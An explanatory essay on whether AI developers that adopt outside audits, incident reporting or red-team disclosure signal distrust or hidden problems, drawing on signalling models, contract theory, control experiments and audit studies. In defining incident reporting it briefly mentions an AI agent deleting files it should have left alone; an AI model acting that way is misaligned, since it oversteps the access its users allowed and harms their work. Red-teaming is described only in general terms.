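# When adopting AI safety audits signals distrust, and how such practices reach a tipping point

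## What is the claim, and which AI safety practices does it concern?

Cost accounting means recording where a project's money came from and how people spent it. Almost every organisation does it today, partly because the records expose theft. If an employee proposes it in a firm where nobody keeps such records, her colleagues may well hear an accusation that someone is stealing. But if every project in the firm already has accounts, colleagues will be suspicious of an employee who proposes to skip them just once, and will wonder what she means to do with the money.

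Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used cost accounting to explain why firms resist prediction markets, which are betting markets whose prices serve as forecasts. In a March 2018 podcast interview, which Wiblin and Harris published as *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), he said that proposing to drop cost accounts would sound like "could we just steal and not talk about it?" A firm can open a prediction market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Hanson argued that proposing one when no project has one amounts to telling colleagues that their assurances are worthless, but once every project has one, asking to skip it amounts to admitting that the work will be late. He described the situation as one of "multiple equilibria" and hoped that prediction markets would some day be as ordinary as cost accounts. The cost-accounting example is a thought experiment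 and doesn't show how firms actually came to keep cost accounts.

The same pattern may hold for safety practices at AI companies. If hardly any developers invite outsiders to check their models, one that does may look as though it has a problem, but once nearly all of them do, one that refuses looks worse. The general claim is that a practice can be stable either when almost no one adopts it or when almost everyone does, and that its meaning reverses between those two states.

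A signal is an action from which observers infer something they cannot see directly, and an adverse signal is one that lowers their opinion of whoever sends it. A stable state is a level of adoption at which no firm has reason to change its own choice. Let *a* be the share of firms that have adopted a practice. Let *D(a)* be the probability that observers assign to a serious hidden problem at a firm that has adopted it, minus the probability they assign at a firm that has not. The claim is that *D* is positive when *a* is near zero and negative when *a* is near one.

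Let *v* be what a firm gains from the practice apart from its effect on reputation (finding problems early, say), minus the fees, staff time and delay. Let *k* be the harm each unit of extra suspicion does to the firm. The firm does better by adopting whenever *v* is larger than *k* × *D(a)*. So "nobody adopts" is stable if *v* is below *k* × *D(0)*, and "everybody adopts" is stable if *v* is above *k* × *D(1)*, which is negative. Both are stable if *v* is between those two values. A practice can therefore go unused for years even when *v* is positive, meaning the firm would benefit from it if reputation didn't matter.

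### The three practices

The claim could apply to several practices that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use or might adopt. Outside checking is the most similar to cost accounting. Its looser form is third-party evaluation, in which people outside the company test a model or its safeguards. The stricter form is an audit, an independent check of the company's claims or practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits cover the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions, and that auditors see non-public information. It distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out deliberate deception, though nobody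 yet knew how to run such an audit when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

Both private organisations and government institutes do this work. Brundage and colleagues point to testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which uncovered safety issues that developers then fixed before release. They propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should get the full report, and that everyone else should get a summary or a redacted version. In the arrangements they found in use, however, developers granted access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. An outsider may therefore learn that an evaluation took place but very little about what the evaluators found. Signals matter most in this situation, because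 the outsider has to rely mainly on the fact that the evaluation happened.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator, a shared database or the public about failures and near misses, such as a model helping someone commit fraud or an AI agent deleting files it should have left alone. The company usually writes the report itself. Who reads it depends on the channel, and customers may never see a confidential report to a regulator. The comparison with cost accounts is looser here because accounts and audits can come out clean, while an incident report is bad news by definition. Observers who read one learn that something went wrong, but also that the company was looking for failures and was willing to admit one. Their judgment of the company depends on how much weight they give to each. A company that has filed no reports may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked for them.

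In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for example by coaxing it into explaining how to build a weapon. The testers may be employees or hired specialists, and a developer can keep the whole exercise private. Red-team disclosure means publishing what they found, commonly in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's behaviour and risks. System cards are public, so people looking for a way round the safeguards can read them, which gives developers an honest reason to withhold some findings. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold some details of their work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats to prevent misuse. A gap in a red-team report is therefore easier to explain innocently than a gap in financial accounts, and this ought to reduce the suspicion that falls on a silent firm even when most others publish.

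All three practices also differ from Hanson's example in who falls under suspicion. His proposer casts suspicion on colleagues, while a company that commissions an audit casts it, if on anyone, on itself. Hanson's situation can still arise inside the company, where somebody has to propose the audit to people whose work the auditors will examine.

### What observers might infer, and who they are

"Adoption looks bad" can mean at least three things, and they are worth keeping apart because different people draw them.

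One inference is "we do not trust our own people". The audience for this is staff, especially the engineers and safety researchers whose tests an outsider is about to repeat. The published case for auditing does imply this distrust, though politely. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders should be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", that close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, and that internal safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An executive who brings in auditors for these reasons is expressing doubt about the company's own staff. This inference is also the closest to Hanson's example, in which the proposer's own colleagues take offence.

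Another inference is that the firm has a problem. Customers, investors and insurers have the most reason to draw it, because they are choosing between companies they cannot see inside. So do regulators, who have to decide where to look first. *D(a)* measures this inference. It hurts the adopter relative to its rivals, and it is the one that could deter a developer with nothing to hide from having an audit.

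People may also infer from an audit that the whole technology is dangerous, and the public and legislators are the likely audience for this inference. Someone who reads that a company hires experts to find out whether its model will help with a biological attack may come away thinking less about that company than about AI. The harm then falls on every developer. The adopter bears only a share of it, and may even gain an advantage over its competitors by being seen as the one that took the danger seriously. This inference could still slow adoption, because rivals who share the harm have a motive to discourage whoever wants to go first. But it would not work in the way the cost-accounting example does, and there is no obvious reason why it should reverse as adoption spreads. Universal checks might confirm the public's fear or calm it. Airliners undergo compulsory inspections, for example, and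 few passengers avoid flying because of them.

These audiences can react to the same announcement in opposite ways. A bank buying AI services may welcome an audit that the developer's own engineers resent. The audiences may also differ about what counts as normal. Investors expect audited financial statements from every listed company, and buyers in regulated industries are used to suppliers with certificates, so an unaudited AI developer may already look odd to them, even if few of its rivals are audited. An engineer is more likely to compare her employer with other AI laboratories. If so, each audience would have its own level of adoption at which the meaning of an audit changes.

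### What would count for and against the claim

Prediction markets, the case for which Hanson devised the analogy, give it only weak support. In a September 2021 interview that Hanania published as *Futarchy*, Hanson put the number of trials in organisations at roughly a hundred over the previous few decades. By his account the prices typically forecast about as well as existing methods or better, most users were satisfied and the costs were modest. The organisations usually shut the markets down anyway. The forecasts had contradicted what people said in meetings, embarrassed them, and then come true. Now, an accusation ought to do its damage at the moment when somebody proposes the market. These organisations had got past that moment and gave up over the results. (They are a selected group, of course. Where the proposal gave too much offence, there was never a trial to count.)

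Hanson has more often explained the resistance differently. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, just before he brought up cost accounting, he said that a manager whose project may fail wants to be able to say that nobody could have seen it coming. A market that has been forecasting a missed deadline for months takes away that excuse. Similarly, in 2011 he wrote in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* that project managers do not want records showing that respected people doubted the project. More recently, in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he attributed the slow uptake to the general difficulty of innovation and to the threat that new ways of governing an organisation pose to the people in charge.

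Managers who think like this fear what auditors will find rather than how adopting audits will look, and the two fears lead to different predictions about AI audits. If the barrier is suspicion of whoever adopts, it disappears once adoption is widespread. Managers who fear the findings will still fear them when every rival is audited too, and they will look for an audit that finds little.

A confidential offer would help to distinguish between the explanations. An evaluator could offer to test a developer's models for free, take as little staff time as possible, and report only to the board, so that nobody outside learns that the test took place. Developers that were put off by the price or worried about what outsiders would infer should accept, while those whose managers dread the findings will still refuse. The evaluator could then offer the same terms, except that it would announce that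 the test took place, but not the results. If developers accept the confidential offer but decline the announced one, that would be good evidence for an adverse signal.

Experiments on observers could test the inference directly. A researcher would describe two companies that are identical except that one has an outside audit, tell some participants that audits are rare in the industry and others that they are nearly universal, and ask which company is more likely to be hiding a problem. If the claim is right, participants should suspect the audited company when audits are rare and the unaudited one when they are nearly universal. Evidence from the field would be customers leaving, investors selling or regulators opening inquiries after a company announces an audit but before anyone has seen a finding. Customers who leave after a company publishes an alarming red-team result may be reacting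 to the result rather than to the decision to publish it.

If early adopters prospered, that would count against the claim, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to prosper. They say a developer that passes a rigorous audit gains an advantage with governments and regulated industries, gives insurers the data they need to offer cover, and stands out from careless rivals who make the same promises while spending less. They do worry that responsible developers will suffer if only some companies take part, but because of the cost of the audits rather than any suspicion the audits raise.

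Cost alone can produce two stable states, which makes the evidence easy to misread. Suppose observers think no worse of an early adopter, so that *D(0)* is zero, and audits cost somewhat more than they bring in, so that *v* is slightly negative. While few companies have audits, nobody wants to pay for one. Once nearly all have them, a company that stops looks suspicious, so they all keep paying. Such an industry would have low adoption for years and then perhaps a sudden rush, even though nobody ever thought badly of the first adopters. If cost is the only obstacle, a donor or a government could remove it by paying for the first few audits, but suspicion of the first companies would remain no matter who paid.

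## How can a good practice count against the firm that adopts it?

People can reasonably be suspicious of an early adopter. If firms with a hidden problem are more likely than others to adopt a practice, people should think worse of a firm when they learn it has adopted the practice, even if the practice is purely beneficial. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the revision.

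In a hypothetical market of 1,000 firms, 200 are troubled (they have a serious hidden safety problem) and 800 are sound. A customer who knows nothing else about a firm should give it a 20% chance of being troubled. Suppose audits are rare and firms mostly commission them after something has gone wrong, so that 60 of the troubled firms (30%) and 16 of the sound ones (2%) hire auditors. Of the 76 audited firms, 60 (79%) are troubled, compared with 140 (15%) of the 924 unaudited firms. A customer who knows only that a firm has hired auditors should therefore conclude that it probably has a serious safety problem.

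Next, suppose that audits are normal. Of the 800 sound firms, 760 have one. So do 120 of the 200 troubled firms, while the other 80 avoid audits for fear of what auditors would find. Having an audit is then mildly reassuring, because 14% of audited firms are troubled, but refusing one is alarming, because the figure for unaudited firms is 67%.

Those two cases reproduce the reversal that Hanson described for cost accounts, but rarity alone does not make an audit look bad. Suppose that audits are even rarer than in the first case, and that the few firms that have them are mostly proud of their safety work and want to show it off. If forty sound firms and two troubled ones adopt audits, 5% of audited firms are troubled, against 21% of the others. An audit is then a good sign, even though fewer than one firm in twenty has one.

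| Case | Troubled firms adopting (of 200) | Sound firms adopting (of 800) | Troubled share of adopters | Troubled share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, after trouble | 60 | 16 | 79% | 15% |
| Nearly universal | 120 | 760 | 14% | 67% |
| Rare, led by sound firms | 2 | 40 | 5% | 21% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what separates the cases:

odds that an adopter is troubled = odds for any firm × (adoption rate among troubled firms ÷ adoption rate among sound firms)

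The odds for any firm are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. In the first case, the ratio in brackets is 30% ÷ 2% = 15, which raises the odds to 15 to 4. In the third case, the ratio is 1% ÷ 5% = 1/5, which lowers the odds to 1 to 20. Adoption is an adverse signal exactly when this ratio is above one. The ratio doesn't include the share of all firms that have adopted.

The rarity of audits does affect how much can be inferred from a firm's choice. When few firms have audits, the firms without them are nearly the whole industry, so their chance of being troubled must stay close to 20%, and a firm loses little by doing nothing. The few adopters can be very different from the average. When nearly every firm has an audit, only the few that refuse can be very different, and they may be better than average. If all 200 troubled firms and 760 of the 800 sound ones had audits, the 40 firms without audits would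 all be sound, and refusing would be the best sign a firm could give.

### Who would want to go first?

Customers don't have the counts in the table, so they have to guess which kind of firm tends to hire auditors by asking why a firm would want one. If no firm has ever adopted audits, they have only this guess to go on, because both adoption rates are zero and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The stability of "nobody adopts" depends on *D(0)*, what observers would make of the first adopter, which in turn depends on the motives they suppose it has. Game theorists usually deal with such cases by assuming that observers ask which kind of player has the most to gain from the unexpected move.

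Whether an audit counts against a firm depends on who sees the results. A troubled firm has more to gain than a sound one from an audit that finds its problems, but also more to lose if outsiders learn of them. If only the board sees the findings, the gain can outweigh the risk, so troubled firms have the stronger reason to hire auditors and outsiders have a fair reason to be wary. If the auditors publish their findings, troubled firms have a reason to avoid audits, so a firm that commissions one looks confident. (Where outsiders expect every sound firm to commission a published audit, not having one starts to look bad, a process called unravelling.) An audit that a company announces but whose results it keeps private is therefore the most open to an unfavourable reading.

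Economists have studied a similar problem in contract negotiations. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, gives the example of a professional athlete who asks his employer for extra health insurance. The employer may conclude that he isn't feeling well and offer a lower salary. In another example, an industrial buyer asks for a guaranteed minimum quantity each month, and the seller concludes that the buyer has nowhere else to go and raises the price. These inferences may be wrong, but they give athletes and buyers a reason to leave the clause out, even if it would make both sides better off.

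One model behind these examples comes from *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (Spier, 1992). The party who designs the contract (the principal) knows something about itself that the other party (the agent) does not. The agent infers the principal's type from what the contract covers, so a gap can be a favourable signal, and a principal with nothing to hide may leave one on purpose. Spier proved that if drafting or enforcing a clause is costly, contracts have more gaps when the principal has private information than when both parties know everything.

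This result depends on cost, because the extra gaps disappear when drafting and enforcement are free. The athlete shows roughly why. A healthy athlete who wants to look healthy could ask for a little less insurance than he would like, rather than none. He drops the clause altogether when the lawyer's fee exceeds the value of that reduced cover. If audits work the same way, suspicion enlarges a barrier that cost has already created, and the two are harder to separate than they look. A donor who paid for the first few audits might persuade sound developers to accept at least a narrow one, since its benefits would no longer have to justify a large fee.

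*Missing Contracts* (Nicolò and Tedeschi, 2004) reaches a different result for prenuptial agreements. These agreements save money on litigation if the marriage fails, yet the paper cites estimates that only 5–10% of Americans sign one. Cost is a poor explanation, because websites sell cheap kits for writing them. Over-optimism may be part of the reason. In interviews that H. Mahar reported in 2003, people estimated the general divorce rate correctly but thought themselves much less likely to divorce than average. However, 60% of respondents also said they would take the proposal of a prenuptial agreement as a bad signal. This is about the closest real-life parallel to Hanson's accusation, although the interviews recorded what people said they would think, not how they reacted to an actual proposal.

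In the model that Nicolò and Tedeschi build on this, each partner privately knows how much he or she is likely to contribute to the marriage. Going without an agreement can cost more, because a divorce may end in court. Those who expect to contribute a lot are less likely to divorce, so they take that risk to show that they expect to contribute a lot. The others sign an agreement. They can't wait and propose one when the marriage is in difficulty, because under some conditions the spouse would take the late proposal as a sign that the proposer has not been contributing enough. All this can happen even if writing the contract costs almost nothing.

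The two models differ on whether suspicion alone can keep a safeguard rare. In the marriage model it can, but only because going without the safeguard is dangerous, and more dangerous for people with something to hide. Skipping an audit would send the same message only if observers believed that a developer with safety problems would not dare to skip one. That is hard to believe, because such a developer may not know it has problems, and much of any harm its model causes will fall on other people. Any company can therefore easily imply that it is too safe to need auditors.

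Rasmusen's own theory offers a milder explanation for why good clauses are left out of contracts. Reading a clause properly takes effort, and a clause that looks helpful may have been written to benefit the proposer at the reader's expense. The reader may therefore reject it without learning anything about the proposer, who loses only what he spent writing it. Customers may likewise ignore many announcements of AI evaluations because they can't tell a rigorous evaluation from a flattering one and lack the time to find out. The developer then gets no credit for its evaluations and would probably stop paying for them, but customers don't trust it any less.

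### What the staff may conclude

The models so far concern outsiders trying to judge a firm. Others concern employees trying to work out what their employer thinks of them, which is the "we do not trust our own people" inference.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models how a reward can be a weak incentive while it lasts and do harm afterwards. In the model, a manager, teacher or parent knows something that the worker, pupil or child does not, either how pleasant the task is or how good the person is at it. A manager who thought a worker able would expect her to try without a reward, so she can infer from the offer of one that the manager has doubts. Suppose that success is worth 100 to her, that trying costs her 40, and that she puts her chance of success at 50%. Trying is worth 50 to her on average, more than the 40 it costs, so she tries. The manager then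 offers a bonus of 20 for success. If the offer makes her lower her estimate to 30%, trying is worth 30% of 120, or 36, and she gives up. A bonus of 40 would keep her going, since 30% of 140 is 42. But when that bonus ends, trying is worth only 30, and she stops doing something she used to do without any bonus.

Monitoring can send the same kind of signal. An AI company's board sees things that individual engineers do not, such as customer complaints and reports from other teams. If it suddenly brings in outsiders to repeat the engineers' safety tests, the engineers may conclude that the board has seen something worrying about their work. The model also allows for them to decide that the tests are harder than they thought, which might make them more careful.

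Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, models a workforce in which some people are selfish, some are always fair, and some are conformists, who behave fairly if they believe that enough others do. The manager knows better than a newcomer how many of each there are. Close supervision or strong financial incentives therefore reveal that the manager expects selfish behaviour, and the conformists come to expect it of their colleagues too. A fixed wage and freedom from close supervision reveal the opposite. For example, a team of ten might have four people who are always careful, three who never are, and three who are careful if they think most of the others are. If the manager leaves the team alone, the three conformists may assume that carefulness is normal, and seven people do careful work. If the manager sends in inspectors, that number could fall to four,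 leaving more careless work than before the inspections.

Employees also form a view of the manager. *Pride and Prejudice* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2008) assumes that people want to be well thought of, and by some audiences more than others. An employee doesn't know what kind of person the manager is, and her use of control suggests to him that she is not worth impressing. He then does less of the work he had been doing to earn her respect. The model also explains why employees work harder for managers who are committed to a mission. A safety researcher who joined an AI company because of its declared concern for safety might therefore feel insulted when it hires auditors. Or she might think better of executives who are willing to be checked, particularly if the auditors examine the executives' decisions as well as hers.

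In all three models, the employee learns something because an informed person chose to impose control and could have chosen not to. If the law requires every company to have auditors, an engineer learns nothing from their arrival about her board's opinion of her.

### The control experiments

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people react badly to control. They paired participants anonymously, one as principal and one as agent. The agent received 120 points and the principal none. The agent could transfer points to the principal, who received two points for each one transferred. Before the transfer, the principal could either let the agent choose any amount, including nothing, or require a small minimum (5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group). Agents said in advance what they would transfer in each case, so the experiment recorded every agent's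 choices both with and without control.

The average transfers were quite different from what agents would give if they cared only about their own points. Such agents would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, and principals facing them should always impose the minimum.

| Minimum available | Average transfer if left free | Average transfer if controlled | Principals who imposed it |
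|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 48% |

A minimum forces the selfish agents to give something, but it also causes some of the generous ones to give less than they would have, which is the hidden cost of control. With a minimum of 5, this reduction was so large that principals who used control could expect less than half of what trusting principals received. With a minimum of 20, the selfish agents had to give enough to make up for what the generous ones held back. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a restriction of their freedom to choose.

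Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which they imposed the minimum of 10 themselves. Agents gave more than they did when a principal had chosen the same minimum. Since the rule was identical, the agents had resented the principal's decision to impose it. This fits the models well, because agents learn nothing about what the principal thinks from a minimum that the experimenter sets.

Later work found a smaller effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiments with the minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants drawn from several groups of students. They mostly found hidden costs again, in that agents who would have been generous gave less when controlled. But these reductions were usually too small to cancel out what control extracted from selfish agents, and overall, principals who imposed the minimum did not lose significantly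 by it. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and marks its outcome as mixed. So the resentment seems to be real, but it is much less certain that control backfires on the person who uses it.

In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Schnedler and Vadovic looked for conditions under which people accept control. They expected less resentment if the control was not aimed at one agent alone, or if it protected something the principal already owned. The hidden costs of control were lower in both situations. A shop assistant may mind a manager who searches only her bag at the end of the day, but she is less likely to mind one who searches everyone's or locks the till.

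### From pairs of students to AI companies

These experiments apply most directly to what happens inside a company. The agent is like a safety researcher who can decide how hard to look for flaws in a new model, and whose manager can't easily require or even notice extra effort. If a board's decision to hire auditors offends her, she can do only what her job requires. The company might lose more from her reduced effort than it gains from the audit, especially if the auditors spend only a few days on a narrow set of tests. In the experiment, the weakest control did the most damage. By loose analogy, a token audit could be the worst choice, because it would insult the staff without catching many flaws.

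A minimum transfer restricts what the agent can do, whereas an auditor mainly examines and reports on what people have done. A researcher who feels watched may well work harder on whatever the auditors examine and neglect the rest, a response the transfer game does not allow. The game's participants were also strangers who met once, and the principals could not explain their decisions. A chief executive can tell staff why the auditors are coming, ask them to help choose the tests, and show them afterwards that the findings led to more resources for their work rather than punishment.

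The experiments provide almost no evidence about customers, investors or regulators. An agent in the game learned what the principal thought of him, but he had no reason to ask whether the principal was hiding a defect, and no third person was watching who might have asked. The reaction that *D(a)* measures, in which outsiders think worse of a company because it has invited a check on itself, therefore never arose. The contract models do describe this kind of inference, but they prove only what reasonable people would infer under stated assumptions, not whether buyers of AI services actually infer it.

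Those buyers also know much more than the customers in the example with 1,000 firms. There are few frontier developers, and anyone who spends millions of dollars on their products has an opinion of them before any audit. If a buyer already thinks a developer is only 5% likely to be troubled, even the ratio of 15 from the first case raises that to 44%, compared with 79% for a firm the buyer knows nothing about. The ratio will also depend on the circumstances. It will be higher for a developer that announces an audit a week after an embarrassing leak, and lower for one that promised in advance to have every new model tested, because buyers then have little reason to wonder why this model is being tested.

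The findings on legitimacy suggest why staff attitudes might change as audits spread. An engineer whose company is the only one with auditors may feel singled out. If every competitor has auditors and they examine every team, her company's audits no longer single her out. Safety audits may also resemble the other situation that Schnedler and Vadovic studied, in which control protected property, because audits protect people whom a model could harm. In the experiment, though, the property belonged to the principal who imposed the control. An engineer may accept a check that protects the public and still object if she thinks the board's aim is to protect itself.

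## When does silence count against a firm instead?

Economists who study disclosure usually start from the opposite prediction to Hanson's. They expect firms with good news to publish it and customers to think the worst of firms that publish nothing. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) traces the argument to several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version of it in 1981.

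Suppose an outside evaluator has scored the safeguards of five AI developers at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free, but cannot publish a false one. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which. While nobody publishes, customers treat every developer as if it scored 60, the average. The developer with 100 therefore gains by publishing. The other four now average 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. That lowers the average of the remaining three to 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Customers then know that the silent developer is the one with 20.

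The same process, called unravelling, would happen with any set of scores, because the best firm in a silent group is always better than the group's average and gains by separating itself from the rest. If unravelling always worked this smoothly, "nobody publishes" could never be a stable state. The best firm would publish first, *D(0)* would be negative, and the industry would reach full disclosure without an outside push.

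In practice, firms keep quiet about a great deal, partly because of the cost of publishing. If publishing a score were as costly as losing 15 points of reputation, the developer with 40 would stay silent and accept being judged at the average of 30, and unravelling would stop there. The other reasons concern what customers know and how they think.

### Why some firms can stay silent

A silent firm may have nothing to publish. Harbaugh and To credit this explanation to Ronald Dye (1985), among others. Suppose the example also includes five developers that nobody has evaluated, and customers can't tell them apart from developers that are hiding a bad score. The unevaluated developers are worth 60 on average, like the evaluated ones. The developers with 100, 80 and 60 still publish, but those with 40 and 20 can now hide among the unevaluated. The seven silent developers average about 51, so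 customers value the developer with 20 at about 51.

As evaluation spreads, developers with poor scores can less easily pass as untested. If evaluators had scored all but one of ten developers, with two developers at each level, those with a score of 40 would publish as well, and customers would then value a silent developer at only 33. Silence can therefore become more damaging as more firms are tested, even if nobody ever thought badly of the firms that went first.

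Firms can also choose to remain ignorant. In the example with five unevaluated developers, one of them could order a private test, publish a score of 60 or more, and withhold anything lower. Customers would then value it at about 69 on average, compared with 51 if it stayed untested, so it has good reason to pay for the test. But if every developer had to publish whatever its evaluator found, no silent developer would be hiding a bad score, and customers would value an untested one at 60. A tested developer would also be valued at 60 on average, so even a small fee would be a reason to skip the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out in 1985 that a rule forcing firms to disclose the results of any test they run may lead them to run none.

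In 1994, Steven Shavell considered a related case in which some firms pay more than others to learn about their own product. Outsiders who don't know a silent firm's costs can't tell whether it found something bad or decided that looking was too expensive.

Finally, customers may not be suspicious enough of a firm that stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have taken advantage of this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their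 expectations were accurate on average.

If customers in the original example assumed a silent developer was worth 45, the developers worth 40 and 20 would both stay silent, although their average is only 30. Customers of AI companies probably get little feedback to correct such a mistake, because a business that trusts a silent developer may never learn what the developer's tests found. A regulator who reads many companies' confidential results would have a better chance of learning what results silent companies usually have.

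### Staying silent to look confident

Sometimes the best firms are silent too, not just those with bad audit results or none. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling, which means declining to send a favourable signal because sending it would look insecure.

In one example, a job candidate must decide whether to say she got good grades in school. Candidates of low, medium and high ability are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer. The medium and high candidates did get good grades, but the low ones would have to lie. The interviewer will also hear from each candidate's former boss, who recommends all of the high candidates, half of the medium ones and none of the low ones.

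Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium candidates bring up their grades. The interviewer then values a medium candidate who does so at 700. If she keeps quiet, she is equally likely to be taken for a 900 or a 400, which averages 650, so she mentions her grades. A high candidate knows that her old boss will praise her, so she can keep quiet and be valued at 900, while mentioning her grades would make her look like a 700. As long as lying costs low candidates at least 300, nobody has a reason to change, and the interviewer's belief is correct.

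Feltovich and colleagues tested this on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, players learned whether they had high, medium or low skill and chose a good or a bad grade. They then received a test score and a salary that depended on both. In some sessions the test score was random, while in others it reflected skill, like the old boss's recommendation. High-skilled players earned a small bonus for choosing a good grade. Even so, by the last round slightly more than half of them chose bad grades in the sessions where the test reflected skill, while hardly any did where it was random. In one of the four sessions with an informative test, however, high-skilled players chose good grades 96% of the time. A formula set the salaries, so the experiment shows that people can learn to countersignal but not that employers would recognise countersignalling.

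An AI developer could signal confidence by refusing an audit only if customers had some other evidence that it was safe, as an interviewer has a candidate's recommendation. Customers know a lot about how well a developer's models work, but a company can build excellent models and still have a serious hidden safety problem. When a famous developer refuses an audit, customers may therefore mistake its technical reputation for evidence of safety and assume its confidence is justified.

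Harbaugh and To's later model is closer to Hanson's claim, because in it "everyone discloses" and "nobody discloses" can both be stable. In their example, a university instructor decides whether to tell her students that she has a PhD. Instructors' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone above one-third has a PhD. Students also form their own impression of her, and better instructors are more likely to make a good one.

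If nobody mentions a PhD, the best instructor can expect a rating of 0.67, while the weakest instructor with a PhD can expect only 0.44. The weakest instructor with a PhD therefore has the most to gain by mentioning it. A student who unexpectedly hears about an instructor's PhD may reasonably guess that she is among the weakest who have one, and rate her at 0.33. That is lower than the 0.44 the weakest can expect by keeping quiet, so even they don't mention it. But if everyone with a PhD mentions it, students will conclude that an instructor who doesn't must lack one, and it becomes worth mentioning.

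This works only because the PhD is fairly easy to get. If only instructors above about 0.52 had one, they would gain by mentioning it no matter how suspicious the students were. Harbaugh and To also prove that everyone with good news will disclose it if the grades are divided finely enough, because the best can then distinguish themselves from the adequate. So a developer that boasts of passing an easy pass-or-fail audit may look worried about its reputation, but a high score on a demanding audit would be worth publishing even if no rival had published one.

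In 1998, Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grades at the entrance. A high proportion had an A, yet the city had to force even these restaurants to display it. Harbaugh and To's model offers an explanation. Diners already had opinions about the good restaurants, so among those with an A, the worst had the most to gain from posting it voluntarily. When the law requires the grade to be posted, or someone else publishes it, displaying it no longer makes a restaurant look anxious.

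To test the theory, they looked at whether economics professors with PhDs at 26 public universities in California used titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabi. Professors in departments with doctoral programmes, where a PhD is least remarkable, were significantly less likely to use a title. This fits the model, although research departments may simply be less formal.

### British companies that kept their auditors

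The best evidence on how outsiders react to a voluntary check comes from Britain, which long required all companies to have a financial audit. In 1994 it exempted the smallest private companies, those with annual turnover up to £90,000, and by 2004 it had raised the limit to £5.6 million. Companies below the limit could keep their auditors or drop them, and lenders could see which they chose.

An audit can reassure a lender because the auditor may find errors in the accounts, and because the company's willingness to hire an auditor may itself be a good sign. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, separated these effects by studying companies that were audited both before and after they became exempt from mandatory audits. Their accounts were as reliable as before, so the only new information was that they had chosen to be audited. Their credit ratings rose.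 The ratings of companies that dropped their auditors fell, but this is harder to interpret because they had both sent a bad signal and lost the auditor's check on their accounts.

In *Real effects of the audit choice*, Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) asked whether the signal affected companies' later behaviour. Simply comparing audited and unaudited companies would be misleading, since a company that plans to borrow has a good reason to hire an auditor. They therefore used a natural experiment in which lenders and investors became able to see that a company had chosen to be audited. Companies that had made this choice then took on significantly more debt, invested more and performed better. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance and weaker for those that had other ways to overcome lenders' doubts. This is what one would expect if lenders learned something new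 from a company's choice to be audited.

Both results go against the idea that volunteering for a check makes a firm look bad. But the British companies were in a different position from the first AI developer to invite auditors. Audits had been universal, so only dropping one needed an explanation. Lenders knew what an audit involved, and they knew the company could get one because it had done so before. Companies also had many innocent reasons to want an audit. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2013) note in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* that theory suggests companies would rationally choose audits even if the law did not require them.

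British lenders were therefore judging companies that stayed with a familiar practice, so the studies are good evidence about *D(a)* when *a* is high or has recently been high. They provide little evidence about *D(0)*. To study that, researchers would need a market where audits had always been rare and a few companies began to buy them.

### Telling people that one used AI

Experiments on people who disclose AI use offer a closer comparison for a practice that is still unusual. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell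 when the disclosure was softened, for example by saying that a person had reviewed the output. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann add that the effect was only slightly weaker among participants with a positive view of technology.

Saying nothing was riskier, however, because trust fell furthest when someone else revealed that a person had used AI. *Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of AI-generated health messages, similarly found that people thought worse of a source if they learned later that it had used AI than if it had told them at the start.

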